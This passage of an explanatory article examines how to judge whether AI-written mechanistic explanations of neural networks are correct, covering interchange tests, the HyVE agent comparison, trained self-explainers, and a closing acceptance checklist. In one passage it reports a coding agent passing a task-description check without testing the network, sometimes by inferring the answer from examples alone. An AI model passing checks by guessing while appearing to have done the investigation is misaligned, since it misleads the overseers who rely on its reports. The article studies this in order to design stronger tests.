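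Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads with their programs while the models ran. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, whereas programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5–10% of the heads. But in TinyLlama, deleting the heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. Many of the best-described heads attend mainly to the first word and contribute little, so replacing them successfully is weak evidence that their programs are correct.

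These programs describe where a head attends, not what information it moves. The test inserts a program's output for a text into the network's run on the same text, so it shows whether the program can replace the head on ordinary inputs. It doesn't test any intermediate step inside the program.

An explanation can identify a subspace by a name and a file of numbers, and use words only for what the subspace does, as researchers do with distributed alignment search. This doesn't work when what the subspace does has no readable description. Even then, an explanation can cover part of the computation, provided it reports how much it leaves out.

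### Accounts too long to understand

Meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the explanation. A complete description of any network is easy to produce, because the network's own code and weights are an exact causal model of it and would pass every interchange test. But reading the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at one number per second would take about 250 years.

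Abstraction is meant to solve this problem by leaving out detail. A reader can also ask about one task instead of the whole network. Someone who wants to know how a Llama model adds two numbers doesn't need a program for each of its hundreds of attention heads.

A short account may not be accurate, though. The carry hypothesis is short, but it predicted only about 65% of swaps in Llama. A longer account might do better, but researchers would then have to choose between accuracy and brevity. Software can run a long program and check its predictions, so people could rely on an account they don't fully understand. That may be enough for predicting a model's behaviour, but much of the reason for wanting an explanation is to understand the model.

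### When the writer is guessing

An AI system may write a plausible account from general knowledge without examining the network. A guess that passes a good test is as well supported as any other hypothesis that passes it, so guessing is a problem mainly when the test is weak.

Khan and colleagues' results show that checking only whether an agent describes a network's overall task correctly is a weak test, because an agent can pass it without intervening on the network. They compared their system, HyVE, with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the transformers. HyVE requires an agent to observe a component, propose a hypothesis and test it by intervention, while Claude Code could use any method. Both described the network's overall task correctly 76.7% of the time, but Claude Code intervened in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the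 task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

The shared score therefore mostly measures how well each system described behaviour. Similarly, removing HyVE's testing stage reduced accuracy on the overall task by only 1–14 percentage points across the full set of 84 transformers, depending on the language model, so many of the first guesses must have been right. Testing is still useful when it doesn't change the final answer, because without it nobody could tell which guesses were correct.

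### Explainers trained on interventions

One way to discourage guessing is to train an explainer on the results of experiments. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results from the prompt, the location of the replacement and the inserted activation.

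In another task, the explainer received a multiple-choice question with a hint and had to predict how Qwen would answer without the hint. The table shows how often each explainer's whole prediction was right.

| Explainer | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen, trained without seeing the activation | 59.9% | – |

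Training clearly worked, and Qwen predicted its own responses better than Llama did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But in the last row, seeing the activation added only about four percentage points. The explainer seems to have learned mostly which changes tend to matter, and to have inferred the rest from the prompt. This takes more than general knowledge of the world, since the untrained copy did so badly, but it doesn't involve reading the particular activation.

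The explainer could solve the hint task in a simpler way. Because it began as a copy of Qwen, it could ignore the hint, answer the question itself and report that answer. This would also explain its advantage over Llama. The method would predict Qwen's behaviour well, but it wouldn't require any account of how the hint affects Qwen.

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, built interchange interventions into the training of written explanations. Their method explains classifiers that label combinations of images and text, for example by deciding whether a meme is offensive. An encoder $E$ turns the input into a vector, and a small network $C_1$ turns the vector into a label. A language model, GPT-2 small, receives the vector and writes an explanation. Another network then converts GPT-2's word scores into a new vector for $C_2$, which has the same structure as $C_1$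 and has to predict the same label. The training loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}}.$$

The parts reward agreement on the label, agreement after swaps, similar weights in $C_1$ and $C_2$, and text that resembles the reference explanations. For the swaps, the researchers choose 20% of the neurons at random and, in both networks, replace their values with those from another input. They prove that if $C_2$ becomes identical to $C_1$ under this training, the whole explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier.

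The proof doesn't cover the content of the explanation. The swaps match neurons in $C_1$ with neurons in $C_2$, and neither set represents anything mentioned in the explanation. If the explanation is "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes", for example, no variable represents stereotypes. $C_2$ also takes as input the scores that GPT-2 gives to all the words in its vocabulary, so information can reach it without appearing in the text.

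To test the explainer, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues altered the encoder's vector until the classifier changed its label, and checked whether the explainer's label changed too. Their score combines this agreement with how often the explainer produced a usable label. Full training gave the highest score in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. In one test on memes, it raised the score from 18, with training on text alone, to 53. The share of usable outputs rose from 10% to 50%, but agreement among them fell from 83% to 55%.

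The score depends on the label and not on the reason that follows "because". When a classifier answered yes to "Is a storm going on?", the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues think this explanation may reveal that the classifier relies on a shortcut. That is a useful hypothesis, and giving the classifier a colour version of the picture, or a black-and-white picture of a calm sky, could test it.

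In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026), the explainer and the network under study are parts of one system. The system removes, suppresses or replaces its own components, observes how its function changes, and trains a "self-model" to predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried. Increasing the number of experiments on pairs of components from 4 to 56 reduced the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a separate experiment, the error rose from 0.0138 to 0.0740 when Tomaszewski scrambled which result belonged to which change, so the self-model's accuracy depends on the real link between a change and its effect.

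The self-model identified which components were redundant, but did not reliably identify which ones depend on working together. Using its predictions to choose changes was not significantly better than using a direct record of earlier results. The self-model predicts the effects of interventions but, as Tomaszewski says, it isn't an explanation for people. Somebody would still have to work out a mechanism from it and state it in words.

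### Agents that test their own hypotheses

HyVE produces statements about mechanisms. The agent writes its own code for each test and gets up to three attempts in total if a hypothesis fails. Khan and colleagues used transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so they could compare the agents' explanations of 163 components with the right answers. They then tried three of the agents on a part of Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, and people judged the explanations of ten components.

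| Agent's language model | Right type of component | Right overall task | Code ran without error | Right roles in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but its code failed almost half the time. Gemini had the best score for describing the overall task but got seven of the ten roles in Llama wrong. It often mistook signals that correlate with the answer for signals that cause it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume that success on small artificial networks will carry over to models like Llama.

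In HyVE, the agent that proposes a hypothesis also designs the test and decides whether the hypothesis passed. The known programs provided an independent check, which isn't available for most real networks. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a larger system that chooses from 32 interpretability methods and verifies its own evidence. In its case studies, all four agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so an error in a hypothesis might survive verification because the agent checking it finds it as plausible as the agent that proposed it.

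Fixed procedures are more independent. Hayes and colleagues used a formula to score Claude's programs on texts that Claude had not seen when writing the programs, so Claude did not decide whether a program passed. An agent could submit its causal model and alignment map to a separate program that chooses the swaps and computes the interchange intervention accuracy. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* recommends linking each hypothesis to specific tests and recording their results, which would let others repeat the tests.

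### When good predictions support a stated mechanism

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes causal hypotheses, which specify the effects of interventions, from mechanistic ones, which identify the entities and processes that produce those effects. An explainer trained on interventions can produce excellent causal hypotheses without stating any mechanistic ones.

Suppose we train an explainer on all 256 results of swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the small network that compares two pairs. It could memorize the results and predict every one correctly, while also writing that the network compares the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth. A separate program that predicts the results from that sentence alone gets only 128 right, so the explainer's perfect score is no evidence that the sentence is true.

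If the explainer instead described the pairwise model, the separate program would get all 256 right. It would also correctly predict the effects of swapping $h_3$ and $h_4$, even if the explainer had never seen such a swap. These results would be good evidence for the sentence because the predictions come from its content and apply to a new kind of intervention.

With ordinary prose, another language model may have to make the predictions, and it could be guessing too. An experimenter can control for this by giving the same reader an explanation of a different component:

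$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy with the explanation}-\text{accuracy with an unrelated one}.$$

Only the gain is evidence for the explanation, and it may come from just one part of the text. Removing or changing one clause at a time would show which parts the predictions depend on.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) cites a 2024 theoretical result by Richens and Everitt that connects reliable prediction across a wide range of interventions with causal models. An explainer that predicts the effects of many kinds of intervention may therefore have learned something like a causal model of the network. But that model would be in the explainer's weights, and the text it writes could still be wrong. *Model Discovery Agent*, which uses a language model to propose causal models of outside systems, also acknowledges that its finite set of tests doesn't establish that it has identified the right causes.

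### A checklist for accepting a generated explanation

Someone deciding whether to accept an AI-written explanation as mechanistic can ask these questions:

1. **Is it complete?** The text, with any attached code, should specify the variables, their possible values, the rules, the location and the range of inputs.
2. **Does the test cover every claim?** Drop any clause that the test could not have refuted.
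3. **Who ran the test?** Someone other than the writer, or a fixed program, should choose new inputs and decide in advance what counts as a pass.
4. **Could a false account have passed?** The explanation should beat a plausible rival, a random location and an untrained network, with an alignment map too simple to do the task by itself.
5. **Do the predictions come from the text?** A separate reader or program should be able to derive them without the explainer's help.
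6. **Are the failures on record?** The report should include failed swaps, code that didn't run and hypotheses that the writer abandoned.

The agent's account of the "x" detector does well on the first two questions. It names a location and a rule, and Khan and colleagues judged that the planned swaps would test the whole claim. But the same agent would decide whether the test had succeeded. Before anyone accepts the account, another program should repeat the swaps on new lists, including some that could favour a rival explanation, such as one in which a block detects "x" only near the start of a list.
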